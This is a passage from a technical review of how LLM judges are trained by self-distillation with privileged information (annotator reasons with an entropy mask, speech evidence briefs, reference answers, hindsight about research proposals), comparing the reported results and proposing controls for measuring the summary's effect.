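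The loss is also concentrated in tokens with extreme entropy shifts. The 30% of tokens with the highest shifts and the 30% with the lowest each have roughly 20 to 28 times as much loss per token as the 40% in between.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reason matters by giving the teacher the reason from a different comparison and looking at the criteria it then favoured. They used a language model's numerical representations of the words to score how similar these were to the criteria in the original reason. At 87 sharpening positions, the average similarity was 0.713 with the right reason and 0.647 with the wrong one. At 71 spreading positions, the figures were 0.646 and 0.610. Both differences are statistically significant, so the teacher responds to what the annotator wrote.

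The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The names of any two criteria are fairly similar, so a score of 0.647 doesn't mean that the wrong reason accounted for most of the result. Hong and colleagues also chose positions where the right reason had a large effect on entropy, so the difference may be smaller at other positions.

### The mask

Their method drops the tokens with the highest entropy shifts from the loss. After the student writes a rationale, the procedure is:

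1. Compute the entropy shift at every token.
2. Rank the tokens of that rationale by their shift.
3. Drop the 70% with the highest shifts.
4. Average the reverse KL over the remaining 30%.

The dropped tokens still appear in the rationale, but the student gets no target for them. The mask drops both the sharpening positions and the tokens whose entropy hardly changed. At some tokens in the second group, the student and teacher disagree completely. If the student gives "Clarity" a probability of 0.97 and the teacher gives "Correctness" 0.97, the two entropies can be equal, and the mask may discard one of the largest corrections in the rationale.

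The mask probably also discards many of the targets for the verdict itself, because both student and teacher are usually certain of the verdict by the end of a rationale, so the shift is close to zero. An exception would be a rationale that argues firmly for the wrong answer, B. The teacher then has both that argument and the annotator's reason for A in its context, so it may be less certain than the student, and the mask would keep the verdict token.

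### Accuracy at two sizes

Hong and colleagues tested the judges on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. RM-Bench includes three phrasings of each answer to check whether style sways a judge. RewardBench 2 sets one good answer against several bad ones. *Open Rubric System* (2026) counts a pairwise judge as correct on RewardBench 2 only if the good answer beats all the others, which helps explain why scores on that benchmark tend to be lower. "RL" below is Dr. GRPO, "SD" is plain self-distillation and "Mask" is self-distillation with the 70% mask. All figures are percentages.

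| Test | 4B RL | 4B SD | 4B Mask | 30B RL | 30B SD | 30B Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat | 68.9 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| RM-Bench code | 73.8 | 73.3 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| RM-Bench maths | 94.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| RM-Bench safety | 90.9 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| RewardBench 2 factuality | 62.7 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
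| RewardBench 2 focus | 75.8 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| RewardBench 2 maths | 86.3 | 85.8 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench 2 precise instructions | 43.1 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.5 | 40.6 | 48.8 |
| RewardBench 2 safety | 83.8 | 85.6 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Total average | 76.14 | 77.70 | 79.04 | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

Plain self-distillation was better than reinforcement learning at the smaller size, but no better overall at the larger one. The masked judge had the highest average at both sizes. At 30 billion parameters it also beat DeepSeek-R1 (80.15) but not Claude Sonnet 4 (84.50). Both are general models from 2025 that Hong and colleagues prompted to act as judges.

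The clearest gains were on chat, factuality and focus, which tests whether a judge can recognise a good, on-topic answer to a general question. The masked judge beat reinforcement learning on these by 6.5, 7.4 and 5.7 points at 30B, and by 9.0, 8.0 and 2.0 points at 4B. Hong and colleagues call these tests subjective because the verdict depends on which criteria the judge applies. The rice comparison shows why they include factuality. A judge that gives most weight to a clear explanation will prefer answer B even if it could have spotted its wrong total.

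Training on annotators' reasons gave no advantage in mathematics, where everyone agrees that answers should be judged on correctness. On RewardBench 2 maths, the masked 30B judge scored 3.3 points lower than the one trained by reinforcement learning, and the one trained by plain self-distillation scored 6.0 points lower. The percentages are consistent with a test of 183 questions, so the masked judge's deficit is six questions.

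The division into subjective and objective tests doesn't explain all the results. Whether an answer follows precise instructions is fairly objective, yet the masked judge gained 6.3 points on that test at the larger size. On RewardBench 2 safety, it was 5.3 points ahead of reinforcement learning at 4B and 4.0 points behind at 30B.

The overall averages also depend heavily on small tests. The five RewardBench 2 categories count equally, but the figures for precise instructions are consistent with a test of only 160 questions. The 30B judge got 13 more of these questions right with the mask than without it, which accounts for about a third of its gain in the overall average over plain self-distillation.

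### Does the choice of positions matter?

Hong and colleagues trained further judges on other selections of tokens. The table shows total averages.

| Tokens kept in the loss | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| All (plain self-distillation) | 77.70 | 80.17 |
| 70% with the lowest shift | 77.53 | 80.63 |
| 50% with the lowest shift | 78.52 | 80.68 |
| 30% with the lowest shift (the mask) | 79.04 | 82.50 |
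| 30% with the highest shift | 78.35 | 79.23 |
| 30% with the largest shift in either direction | 77.73 | 79.73 |
| Random 30% | 77.80 | 79.55 |
| 30% where the student is least certain | 77.53 | 79.57 |
| 30% where the teacher is least certain | 77.50 | 78.61 |

The mask did better than every alternative at both sizes, and any gain from random masking was within chance variation, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the mask's gain. An independent study of judges, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also found that the choice of tokens matters. It gives more weight to tokens that become more likely when the teacher sees a rubric, and removing this weighting lowered its judge's average by 0.7 points.

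However, the results don't fit the sharpening explanation very well. Keeping the 70% of tokens with the lowest shifts removes all the tokens with the highest shifts, yet it raised the 30B average by only 0.5 points and slightly lowered the 4B average. Most of the improvement came from also dropping the middle 40%, which account for only about 3% of the loss, judging by measurements on the untrained model. At 4B, a judge trained only on the tokens with the highest shifts did better than plain self-distillation, although training on those tokens supposedly teaches memorisation.

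There may be a better explanation of why the mask works, or some of the differences may be noise. Hong and colleagues also compared the 70% mask with other settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which favours whichever setting happened to do best there.

They also collected the criteria that the trained 30B judges named on 300 comparisons from each of three datasets, and grouped those with similar meanings. The masked judge's criteria formed 4 to 26 more groups than those of the judge trained by plain self-distillation, depending on how strictly similarity was defined. This fits the idea that the mask preserves a wider range of criteria, but it doesn't show that the wider range caused the higher accuracy.

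### Choosing the best of eight answers

Hong and colleagues also tested how well the 30B judges select responses. Another model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote eight responses to each creative-writing prompt. A judge compared the responses in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one remained. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winner with a reference response.

| Judge that ran the tournament | Winner preferred to the reference |
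|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 55.6% |
| Plain self-distillation | 61.2% |
| Self-distillation with the mask | 63.2% |

Most of the gain came from self-distillation, and only two points came from the mask. Hong and colleagues report no result for responses chosen at random or by the untrained judge, so the table shows which judge selects better responses but not how much any of them helps. They also did not train a model on the judge's verdicts in this test.

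### Longer rubrics did not help

In an appendix, Hong and colleagues replaced the annotators' reasons with rubrics that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each comparison. The rubrics averaged 2,062 characters, nearly eight times as long as the reasons. They tried this only with the 4B model.

| What the teacher saw | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | Total average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, no mask | 83.66 | 71.74 | 77.70 |
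| Rubric, no mask | 84.14 | 67.08 | 75.61 |
| Reason, with mask | 84.72 | 73.36 | 79.04 |
| Rubric, with mask | 84.61 | 70.69 | 77.65 |

The mask helped with both reasons and rubrics. Training with rubrics worked about as well as training with reasons on RM-Bench, but worse on RewardBench 2. Without the mask, the judge trained with rubrics did slightly worse overall than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which averaged 76.14.

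Hong and colleagues suggest that annotators' reasons cover the few points that decided the preference, while a generated rubric adds criteria that had little to do with it. Their comparison also changed the judge's instructions, from identifying the most important qualities to identifying a ranked rubric, so the length of the text isn't the only difference. But the result agrees with the experiments on problem-solving models, in which the fullest summary seldom produced the best student.

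### What the student may have learned

The reasons usually name the winner, so the student can learn from them which answer annotators prefer, but it can also learn this from reinforcement learning on the label. Unlike the label, the reasons also explain the preference, and the choice of criteria is the part of the explanation that most plausibly carries over to new comparisons. The concentration of loss on criteria and the gains on chat and factuality both fit this account.

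Chen, Zhao and colleagues provide a better test, because their rubrics describe qualities to compare and are not supposed to favour either answer. Their judge, STEP-GRM, learns partly from a teacher that sees such a rubric and partly from rewards for its verdicts. Removing the teacher's rubric from training lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks by only 0.8 points, from 79.7 to 78.9. In a separate evaluation on HelpSteer3, it lowered agreement between the judge's criteria and those of human annotators from 35.3% to 28.8%, but lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. The rubric affected the criteria the judge named much more than its verdicts, which supports the idea that criteria transfer but suggests that better criteria may improve accuracy only a little.

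Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge on reasons from the same dataset as Hong and colleagues, but without a teacher. They rewarded it for reaching the right verdict and for giving reasons that matched the annotators'. Their 30B judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.9% when rewarded for the verdict alone, and 74.9% on chat, compared with 68.7%. Hong and colleagues' masked judge gained about as much over its own verdict-only baseline, 2.0 points overall and 6.5 on chat. The reasons seem to help with either training method, so the benefit may not depend on distillation.

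Alternatively, much of the effect may come from telling the teacher which side won. A teacher that knows A won might favour whichever criteria make A look good. Replacing the reason with one from another comparison doesn't test this, because it changes both the stated winner and the criteria. A more direct test would train one student from a teacher that sees only the sentence naming the winner, and another from a teacher that sees only the rest of the reason, but Hong and colleagues trained neither.

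Several other results that would help to settle the question are missing from their paper and its appendices:

- **The untrained judge's accuracy.** No table gives it, so the gain over reinforcement learning could partly reflect harm done by reinforcement learning. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists an untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct judge at 75.2% on RM-Bench chat, well above the 68.9% that Hong and colleagues report after reinforcement learning. But the prompts differ, and the model may be a different version, so this is only a hint.
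- **The teacher's accuracy when it sees the reason.** Without this figure and the untrained judge's, nobody can calculate the recovery rate. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 don't come with annotators' reasons, so the teacher's accuracy would have to come from held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons.
- **Repeated training runs.** Each figure appears to come from one run, and the judge wrote one sampled rationale per test prompt. The gains of six or more points on chat and factuality are more convincing than the differences of one or two points between masks.
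- **A student trained with shuffled reasons.** Hong and colleagues swapped reasons only to measure the teacher's choice of criteria, and never trained a student that way.

The last omission matters most for the claim that the student learned from the annotators. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows, in experiments on problem-solving models, that even an unrelated solution in the teacher's prompt clearly changes the training signal. If a judge trained with shuffled reasons made similar gains on chat and factuality, the content of the reasons could not explain the gains.

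## Judges trained with measurement briefs, reference answers and later outcomes

A judge's teacher can use other kinds of information besides an annotator's reason. In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a brief about two voice recordings. They also trained one student from a teacher with the brief and another from the same teacher without it, a comparison missing from the HelpSteer3 study. In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) had already used reference answers to train judges that score chatbot responses. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used what happened after a research proposal, and added the teacher's corrections to the student's prompt instead of updating its weights.

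| Study | What only the teacher sees | What the student receives from it | What the test compares the judge with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | A brief about the two recordings | A target at every token of its rationale | Majority votes of human listeners |
| Ye and Ng | A reference answer written by GPT-4 | A distribution over scores | GPT-4's scores |
| Fan and colleagues | Finished work, citations and community response | A revised rubric, rules and written lessons | Labels from language models, and some researchers' choices |

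### From 315 human comparisons to 10,000 machine labels

The speech judge receives an English recording and two Japanese versions of the same sentence. It picks the better version overall and chooses A, B or a tie on each of five dimensions: speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation, and audio artifacts such as clicks or background noise. Its rationale should point to something a listener can hear. Native Japanese speakers, usually three per pair, judged 315 pairs for development and 290 for testing.

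That was too few to train on, so Huo and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label thousands more. On its own, Gemini called a tie in 19.8% of dimension judgments, while the human majority did so in 55.1%. Huo and colleagues used the 315 development comparisons to correct for this in three steps.

1. **Select measurements.** They screened 14 automatic measurements of the recordings, including the similarity of two voices and the error rate of a speech recogniser. They kept a measurement if the difference between A and B predicted held-out human verdicts better than the overall frequencies of A, B and ties did. Measures of duration and loudness over time worked best, for timing. No measurement passed for artifacts.
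2. **Turn each measurement into probabilities.** For a difference Δ between the two recordings, the probabilities of A, a tie and B are softmax(α + β(Δ − μ)/σ), where μ and σ put the difference on a standard scale, and α and β come from fitting the listeners' verdicts.
3. **Give the probabilities to Gemini as hints.** Gemini still hears the recordings and can overrule the hints. It then writes five dimension verdicts with rationales and picks an overall winner.

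Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is (0, 0.5, 0) and β is (1, 0, −1). If the two recordings have an average difference in timing, the probability of a tie is 0.45. If A is better by one standard unit, the probabilities become 0.57 for A, 0.35 for a tie and 0.08 for B. Unlike the raw measurement, the hint therefore shows how much a measured difference usually matters to listeners.

Huo and colleagues tested the hints on 272 of the test comparisons. They scored the dimension verdicts by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives A, B and ties equal weight. The hints raised Gemini's macro-F1 on the dimensions from 42.3 to 48.5 out of 100. They also cut the average gap between its tie rates and the listeners' from 35.2 to 24.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy fell from 71.3% to 69.9%, a change within chance variation.

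After filtering, 9,797 labelled comparisons remained. Most of the students trained on 7,840 of them.

### What the evidence brief added

The students are 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni models that accept audio. In the distillation runs, the student writes its judgement from the recordings alone, and a frozen teacher assesses every token. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the runs with privileged information, the teacher also receives an "evidence brief" that Huo and colleagues derived from Gemini's labelling.

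The paper doesn't include an example of a brief, even in the appendices, or explain whether the briefs state Gemini's verdicts. If they do, the teacher may simply pass on Gemini's labels.

The table gives averages over three training runs. All values are percentages except the dimension score. The 30-billion-parameter teacher is Qwen3-Omni, which had no training on this task. "Listeners agreed" means that at least 80% of them chose the same winner.

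| Student's training | Overall accuracy | Listeners agreed | Listeners split | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Gemini's labels | 69.54 | 81.76 | 52.22 | 52.37 |
| 30B teacher without the brief | 56.78 | 58.04 | 55.00 | 37.51 |
| 30B teacher with the brief | 73.79 | 87.25 | 54.72 | 44.61 |
| Fine-tuned 7B teacher with the brief | 71.72 | 85.10 | 52.78 | 52.15 |

The brief raised the overall accuracy of the 30B teacher's student by 17 points. With 290 test comparisons, an accuracy near 74% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance can't explain that gain. But chance could explain the student's 4.25-point lead over fine-tuning on fixed labels, which is about 12 comparisons. The three training runs gave similar results, but all used the same test comparisons, so their agreement doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

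The gain came entirely from comparisons on which listeners agreed. When listeners split, accuracy stayed at about 55% with or without the brief. The majority in a split panel depends partly on which three people listened, and no student can infer that from the recordings.

Overall accuracy is also where the acoustic hints should have helped least, because they included no recommendation about the overall winner and didn't make Gemini better at choosing one. The students' gain therefore most likely came from Gemini's own assessment of the recordings, passed on through the brief. If so, the experiment shows that a brief can convey a stronger model's judgement to a student, but it doesn't show that the measurements did much to improve the overall verdict.

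The judge distilled from the 30B teacher had a dimension score of 44.61, compared with 52.37 for the fine-tuned judge. The same teacher produced an even lower score without the brief, so the brief didn't cause the gap. Huo and colleagues attribute the low score to the teacher, which had never learned their rubric. A smaller teacher that had learned it through fine-tuning on Gemini's labels produced a student with almost the same dimension score as the fine-tuned judge.

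A single run with English and Spanish recordings gave a weaker result. The student of the 30B teacher chose the right winner in 67.1% of comparisons, only about one point more than students fine-tuned on fixed labels. Its dimension score was again lower, at 45.6 against 50.0. The lead over fine-tuning may therefore be specific to the Japanese test, or noise.

### Convincing rationales for wrong verdicts

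The student of the 30B teacher wrote rationales averaging 488 tokens, compared with 322 for the student of the fine-tuned teacher. Japanese-speaking raters listened to the recordings and then compared rationales from the two students without knowing which student wrote each one. Both rationales in a pair supported the same overall winner, so raters couldn't prefer one just because they agreed with its choice.

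The raters preferred the longer rationales in 15 of 25 judgments and the shorter ones in 5. On the quality of the audible evidence, they preferred the longer ones by 13 to 2. But the longer rationales had this advantage mainly where a dimension verdict was wrong or both students had picked the wrong winner. Huo and colleagues suggest that raters may have been responding to length and persuasiveness rather than reliable diagnosis.

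The sample is small, and the raters were inconsistent. When a comparison appeared twice in the wider study, the overall preferences matched only 27% of the time. The result still suggests that developers who check a distilled judge by inspecting its rationales could be misled, because detailed evidence can make a wrong verdict look well supported. GPT-5.4 read the rationales without hearing the recordings and scored how precisely each one located its evidence, but its scores barely predicted which evidence listeners would prefer.

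Training on rationales didn't clearly improve verdicts either. In single runs of ordinary fine-tuning, students trained on verdicts with and without rationales both reached 70.69% overall accuracy. The dimension score was slightly higher without rationales, at 52.96 against 51.49. The Pinterest judge did benefit from training on rationales, so their value may depend on the task or how carefully developers filter them.

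### Self-Judge: learning to score without the reference

Ye and Ng wanted a chatbot to withhold its answer when a judge predicts that the answer is poor. The judge has to score the answer without a reference answer, but reference answers are available for training. Their method, Self-J, uses them both to create the training scores and to inform the teacher.

They created the scores for 30,000 instructions as follows:

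1. A chat model answers the instruction.
2. The same model sees a reference answer from GPT-4 and rates its own answer from 1 to 10.
3. A separate program measures how similar the answer and the reference are in meaning, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.
4. A weighted average of the rating and the similarity becomes the training score. Ye and Ng chose the weight using 150 answers that GPT-4 had scored.

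They then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the judge. It processes each case twice, once with the reference and once without. With x for the instruction and the answer, s for the reference and c for the training score, the loss for one case is

L = −log p(c | x, s) − β log p(c | x) + γ KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, s) ).

The first term trains the teacher to predict the score with the reference, and the second trains the student to predict the score without it. The KL term pulls the student's predictions toward the teacher's, which it treats as fixed. Ye and Ng set β to 2 and γ to 0.3. The teacher and student share all weights, so every update changes both.

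In the rice example, a teacher that sees the reference answer "750 grams" might assign a high probability to a score of 3 for answer B and lower probabilities to 2 or 4, so the student also learns which scores are nearly right.

The main test used 850 instructions. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and GPT-4's, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the answers of five chat models.

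| Judge | Without the reference | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models rating their own answers | 11.46 | 47.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.62 | 70.42 |
| Trained on the scores, no self-distillation | 54.56 | — |
| Self-J | 58.65 | 70.34 |

Self-distillation improved the correlation for all five chat models, by 1.7 to 6.6 points. On average, it closed about a quarter of the gap between the judge trained without it and Self-J with the reference. Most of the improvement over the untrained judges came from training on the scores alone.

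The ablation doesn't measure the full value of the reference, because both trained judges learned from scores that the reference helped create. The ablation also removes the teacher's prediction term along with the KL term, and practice at scoring with the reference might have improved the shared weights even without imitation of the teacher.

GPT-4 wrote the references and also produced the test scores while seeing a reference. A high correlation with those scores therefore shows agreement with GPT-4, but not necessarily with people. This probably raised the correlation most for the judges that had the reference, since they and GPT-4 were comparing the answer with the same text.

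Self-distillation also showed no advantage when a judge had to choose among answers to the same question. In one test, judges picked the best of 32 answers by WizardLM, a 13-billion-parameter chat model. WizardLM's usual answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 12.0% of cases. Self-J's choices raised that to 15.9%, but a simpler judge, trained only on the chat model's self-ratings without self-distillation, raised it to 17.2%. Ye and Ng point out that this task doesn't require scores to be comparable across questions. The simpler judge also learned from different scores, so the comparison doesn't show that self-distillation made the judge worse.

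In the 2026 speech study, the teacher assesses every word of the student's rationale, whereas Self-J's teacher can correct only the single score that its judge outputs. The speech study's teacher is also frozen during training and can be a different, larger model. Human listeners decided which verdicts were right in the speech test, so its results are better evidence of agreement with people than Self-J's.

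### Hindsight about research proposals

Fan and colleagues wanted a judge that sees only a research proposal and the literature available at the time, but learns from what happened to earlier proposals. They took papers on quantum algorithms from SciRate, a site where readers recommend preprints, and had a language model rewrite each paper as a proposal, turning its results into aims or hypotheses. The teacher also saw the finished methods and results, later literature, citations and other researchers' responses.

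The student has two jobs. It scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It also says which of two proposals is the better research direction, by calculating

U = w · (s(A) − s(B)) + Σ_r α_r (a_r(A) − a_r(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the two sets of scores and w holds the weights of the criteria. Each rule r has a strength α_r, and a_r shows whether the rule applies to a proposal. The student chooses A if U is positive and B if it is negative.

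Training, which Fan and colleagues call Privileged Hindsight Distillation, goes through repeated rounds:

1. The student judges training proposals with its current rubric, rules and memory.
2. An analyser finds judgments that disagree with reference labels made using hindsight.
3. The teacher studies these failures with the later evidence and proposes changes to the rubric, rules or memory.
4. A leakage check screens the changes, and a test on held-out proposals decides whether to keep them.

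The teacher turns recurring errors into changes to the rubric. For example, the student often gave the top novelty score to new arrangements of known methods. The revised rubric allows a 2 for such work and reserves a 3 for something like a new basic operation or formal object. Isolated errors become lessons in a case memory, and the system retrieves the most relevant lessons for each new proposal. According to one lesson, a proposal with many components can still be parsimonious if they all serve one central mechanism.

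For the rice comparison, such a lesson might be "If the user will act on a number, check the number before rewarding the explanation." It would leave out the annotator's finding about answer B.

### The leakage check

A revision may draw on hindsight, but the student must be able to apply it using the proposal alone. The auditor therefore rejects text that contains later outcomes, citation counts, reference scores or preferred answers. It also rejects rules that depend on information unavailable at the time, or that apply mainly to one paper or a narrow group of papers. If a preference depends only on later events and nothing in the proposal could have indicated it, the teacher is told to propose no rule for that case.

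A revision that passes must also improve results on held-out proposals. For the criterion scores, the average error must fall by more than 0.01, and no more than 5% of previously correct judgments may become wrong. Fan and colleagues don't report how many revisions failed either check.

The audit covers only the text of the revisions. The language model's original training may already have included information about which papers became influential, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for this. A general rule could also introduce hindsight without mentioning any outcome, if it favours a property shared by many later successes and so encodes which ideas became popular. Fan and colleagues put different papers in the training and test sets, but they don't describe separating them by date, so the results don't show how well such rules would work on newer proposals.

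### Results with hindsight

Fan and colleagues ran the procedure with four language models, including a smaller version of GPT-5.4. The first two columns of figures show the average error per criterion on the 0–3 scale, and the last two show the share of proposal pairs that the student judged correctly in both presentation orders.

| Model | Error before | Error after | Pairs correct before | Pairs correct after |
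|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.216 | 0.183 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.292 | 0.233 | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.275 | 0.217 | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.258 | 0.216 | 36.7% | 76.7% |

Both measures improved for every model, but the test of pairs probably used only about 30 pairs, since all its results are multiples of one thirtieth. If so, the gain for GPT-5.5 was five pairs.

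The reference labels come from language models too. For the pairs, they are the majority vote of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, each with access to the later evidence. Three of the four students are therefore learning to agree with a panel that includes their own underlying model.

An ablation with GPT-5.4 mini separates the teacher's hindsight from the rest of the procedure.

| Version | Average error | Pairs correct |
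|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.292 | 56.7% |
| Revision by a teacher without hindsight | 0.242 | 53.3% |
| Revision by a teacher with hindsight | 0.233 | 66.7% |

About 85% of the reduction in error came from revision without hindsight. The teacher's later evidence seems to have mattered more for choosing between proposals, although the difference there is about four pairs. As in Ye and Ng's ablation, the labels appear to contain the privileged information in both conditions, because the student's failures are still disagreements with labels made using hindsight.

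Fan and colleagues also tested the system against human preferences. Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each compared 25 pairs of proposals. The system adapted to each researcher using 15 of these pairs and predicted their choices on the other 10, making only 70 predictions in total. It scored 0.693 on a measure of the share of correct pairs that gives more weight to confident choices. A version without hindsight distillation scored 0.670, but it also started from random weights for the criteria. The human data therefore give little evidence that hindsight makes the judge agree better with researchers.

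### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

In Fan and colleagues' method, training does not change the language model. A developer can read a new rule, test it separately and delete it if it causes errors. After ordinary distillation, a wrong lesson is spread across the model's weights, and removing it usually requires further training.

The student can learn only what the teacher puts into words. In the speech study, by contrast, the student could also learn distinctions that no one had described, such as how strong a foreign accent usually has to be to change a verdict. Prompt space is also limited, and the judge has to read the rubric and the retrieved lessons every time it runs.

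Unlike training on a teacher's probabilities, written rules also don't average over summaries that point to different verdicts. Fan and colleagues instead rely on the teacher to suggest no rule when the proposal doesn't determine the verdict, and on held-out tests to reject rules that don't generalise.

### What each student inherited

The speech students closely resembled their teachers. Without a brief, the 30B teacher chose the right winner in 57.2% of comparisons, and the student it trained without one did so in 56.8%. When the teacher had the brief, the student's overall accuracy was between 72.1% and 73.8%, whether it started as the original model, a fine-tuned one or one trained by reinforcement learning. Huo and colleagues don't report the teacher's own accuracy with the brief, so the recovery rate is unknown.

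Students don't copy every habit of their source, and ties are one example. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each source called a tie. The student shown has the fine-tuned 7B teacher, so student and teacher both learned from Gemini's labels.

| Dimension | Listeners | Gemini with hints | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 52.0 | 18.1 | 34.3 |
| Emotion | 25.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
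| Timing | 39.6 | 12.6 | 4.6 |
| Pronunciation | 70.4 | 46.8 | 72.9 |
| Artifacts | 87.9 | 64.7 | 87.8 |

The student learned from Gemini to call few ties on emotion, and it called even fewer than Gemini on timing. On pronunciation and artifacts, it called many more ties than Gemini and came close to the listeners' rate. The student may have chosen the most common verdict when it could not tell which was right, which would make common verdicts even more common and the others rarer. That would fit the results on timing, pronunciation and artifacts, but not on speaker, where Gemini rarely called ties and the student called them more often.

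Ye and Ng's student was nearly as accurate as the method that produced its training scores. On the test instructions, that method's scores, made with the reference, had a correlation of 59.98 with GPT-4's, and the student's scores, made without it, had a correlation of 58.65. The trained teacher did much better with a reference, at 70.34, and the student's shortfall fits Chen and colleagues' model of judging without a reference.

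Fan and colleagues' student model learned general rules from its teacher and sometimes applied them too widely. One test proposal, *Quantum Hamiltonian Descent*, had reference scores of 3 for generality and 2 for each of the other criteria. Before training, the student gave it 3 for novelty, 0 for parsimony and 1 for algorithmic complexity, and matched the reference on the rest. After training, it scored novelty correctly and raised parsimony to 1, but lowered generality from the correct 3 to 2. The teacher had learned from other proposals that several variants of one task don't amount to broad generality, and the student seems to have applied this rule to a proposal that was general.

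These students can also inherit mistakes that no human label would correct. In the HelpSteer3 study, people wrote the reasons that the teacher saw, but here language models produced nearly all the labels and scores used in training. The human verdicts came mainly from the 315 comparisons used to calibrate Gemini's hints. Even with those hints, Gemini disagreed with the listeners' choice of winner in about 30% of the test comparisons.

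## Separating the effect of the summary from the effect of distillation

Hinton and colleagues' digit experiments showed that a student can improve through distillation alone. The teacher may also be a larger model, reason at greater length or have a different prompt. Comparing the trained student with the untrained judge therefore measures the combined effect of the summary and all these factors. To measure the summary's effect separately, developers need a control, a second student trained the same way but with a teacher that has no summary or has one from another case. Several studies from 2026 trained such controls, but their students were models that solve problems, mostly in mathematics, not judges.

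### Recovery rate and the control

Let a₀ be the accuracy of the untrained judge, a_T that of the teacher with its summary, and a_S that of the student. The recovery rate is

(a_S − a₀) / (a_T − a₀).

Suppose the untrained judge is right in 60% of comparisons, the teacher in 90% and the student in 72%. The student has closed 12 points of a 30-point gap, so its recovery rate is 40%. Now suppose the control reaches 69%. Then 9 of the 12 points came from distillation in general, and only 3, a tenth of the 30-point gap, came from the summary.

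A 3-point difference is also hard to measure. If exactly one of the two students is right in 15% of comparisons, the difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points on a test of 1,000 comparisons and 2.2 points on a test of 300. The smaller test could not distinguish this summary from a useless one, although it would easily detect the student's 12-point gain over the untrained judge.

The recovery rate depends on the teacher as well as the student. If the summary names the winner, the teacher may be right 100% of the time without judging anything. The same student's recovery rate would then be 12/40, or 30%, even though it had learned just as much.

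### A test on the verdicts that the summary changed

A stricter test would look only at cases where the summary changes the teacher's mind. This is a proposal, not an established measure. Developers would run the teacher twice on held-out comparisons, once with the summary s and once without it, and keep the cases where the verdicts differ:

D = { x : v_T(x, s) ≠ v_T(x) }.

The score is the fraction of cases in D where the student, reading only x, gives the teacher's verdict v_T(x, s). In self-distillation, the untrained judge is the teacher without its summary, so it scores zero by construction.

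In the same example, suppose the summary changes the teacher's verdict in 300 of the 1,000 comparisons and corrects an error each time. The student might agree with the teacher on 130 of these, and the control might agree with it on 100, while each gets 590 of the other 700 right. That gives the overall accuracies of 72% and 69%. On the changed verdicts alone, the student scores 43% and the control 33%. The gap is 10 points instead of 3, so the summary's contribution is easier to see.

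The test needs summaries for the held-out cases but no human labels. It includes cases where the summary misled the teacher, because a student that copies such a mistake has still learned from the summary.

The control is still necessary because many changed verdicts will be near ties, and any further training will flip some of those. A student usually can't score perfectly, since it can't predict a preference that depends only on which annotator wrote the reason. If the judge samples its rationales, verdicts will also differ between runs by chance, so developers should average several runs before deciding which verdicts changed.

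### Why an identical teacher has nothing to teach

The obvious control is to delete the summary from the teacher's prompt, but in self-distillation this can result in no training. If the teacher and student have the same weights, input and settings, their distributions are equal at every token. The KL divergence is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the student doesn't change. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) point out in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* that the student never updates in this kind of control.

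Bare verdicts are an exception, because a judge that trains on its own likelier verdict becomes more confident without any new information.

Deleting the summary from the teacher's prompt works as a control when the teacher and student still differ in some other way. Huo and colleagues could compare speech judges trained with and without a brief because their main teacher was a larger model than the student. When the summary is the only difference, replacing it with a summary from another case is more useful. This keeps the instructions, length and style of the teacher's prompt but removes the relevant content.

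Such a summary does produce a training signal. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* measures the forward KL on the same student attempts while varying the material in the teacher's prompt. Averaged over ten models, it was 0.108 with the right solution, 0.054 with a solution to an unrelated problem, and 0.016 with only the right answer. An irrelevant solution can therefore cause half as much divergence as the right one.

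Shuffling summaries between comparisons needs more care when training a judge. Annotators' reasons usually name the winner, so a reason taken from another comparison will name the wrong answer about half the time. A teacher that follows it would produce harmful targets, which would make the genuine reasons look better than they are. Developers could avoid this by swapping reasons only between comparisons with the same winner. Both teachers would then be given the correct winner, but only one would be given the reasons for that particular comparison, so the difference between their students would measure the value of the explanation.

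### What students gain without a solution

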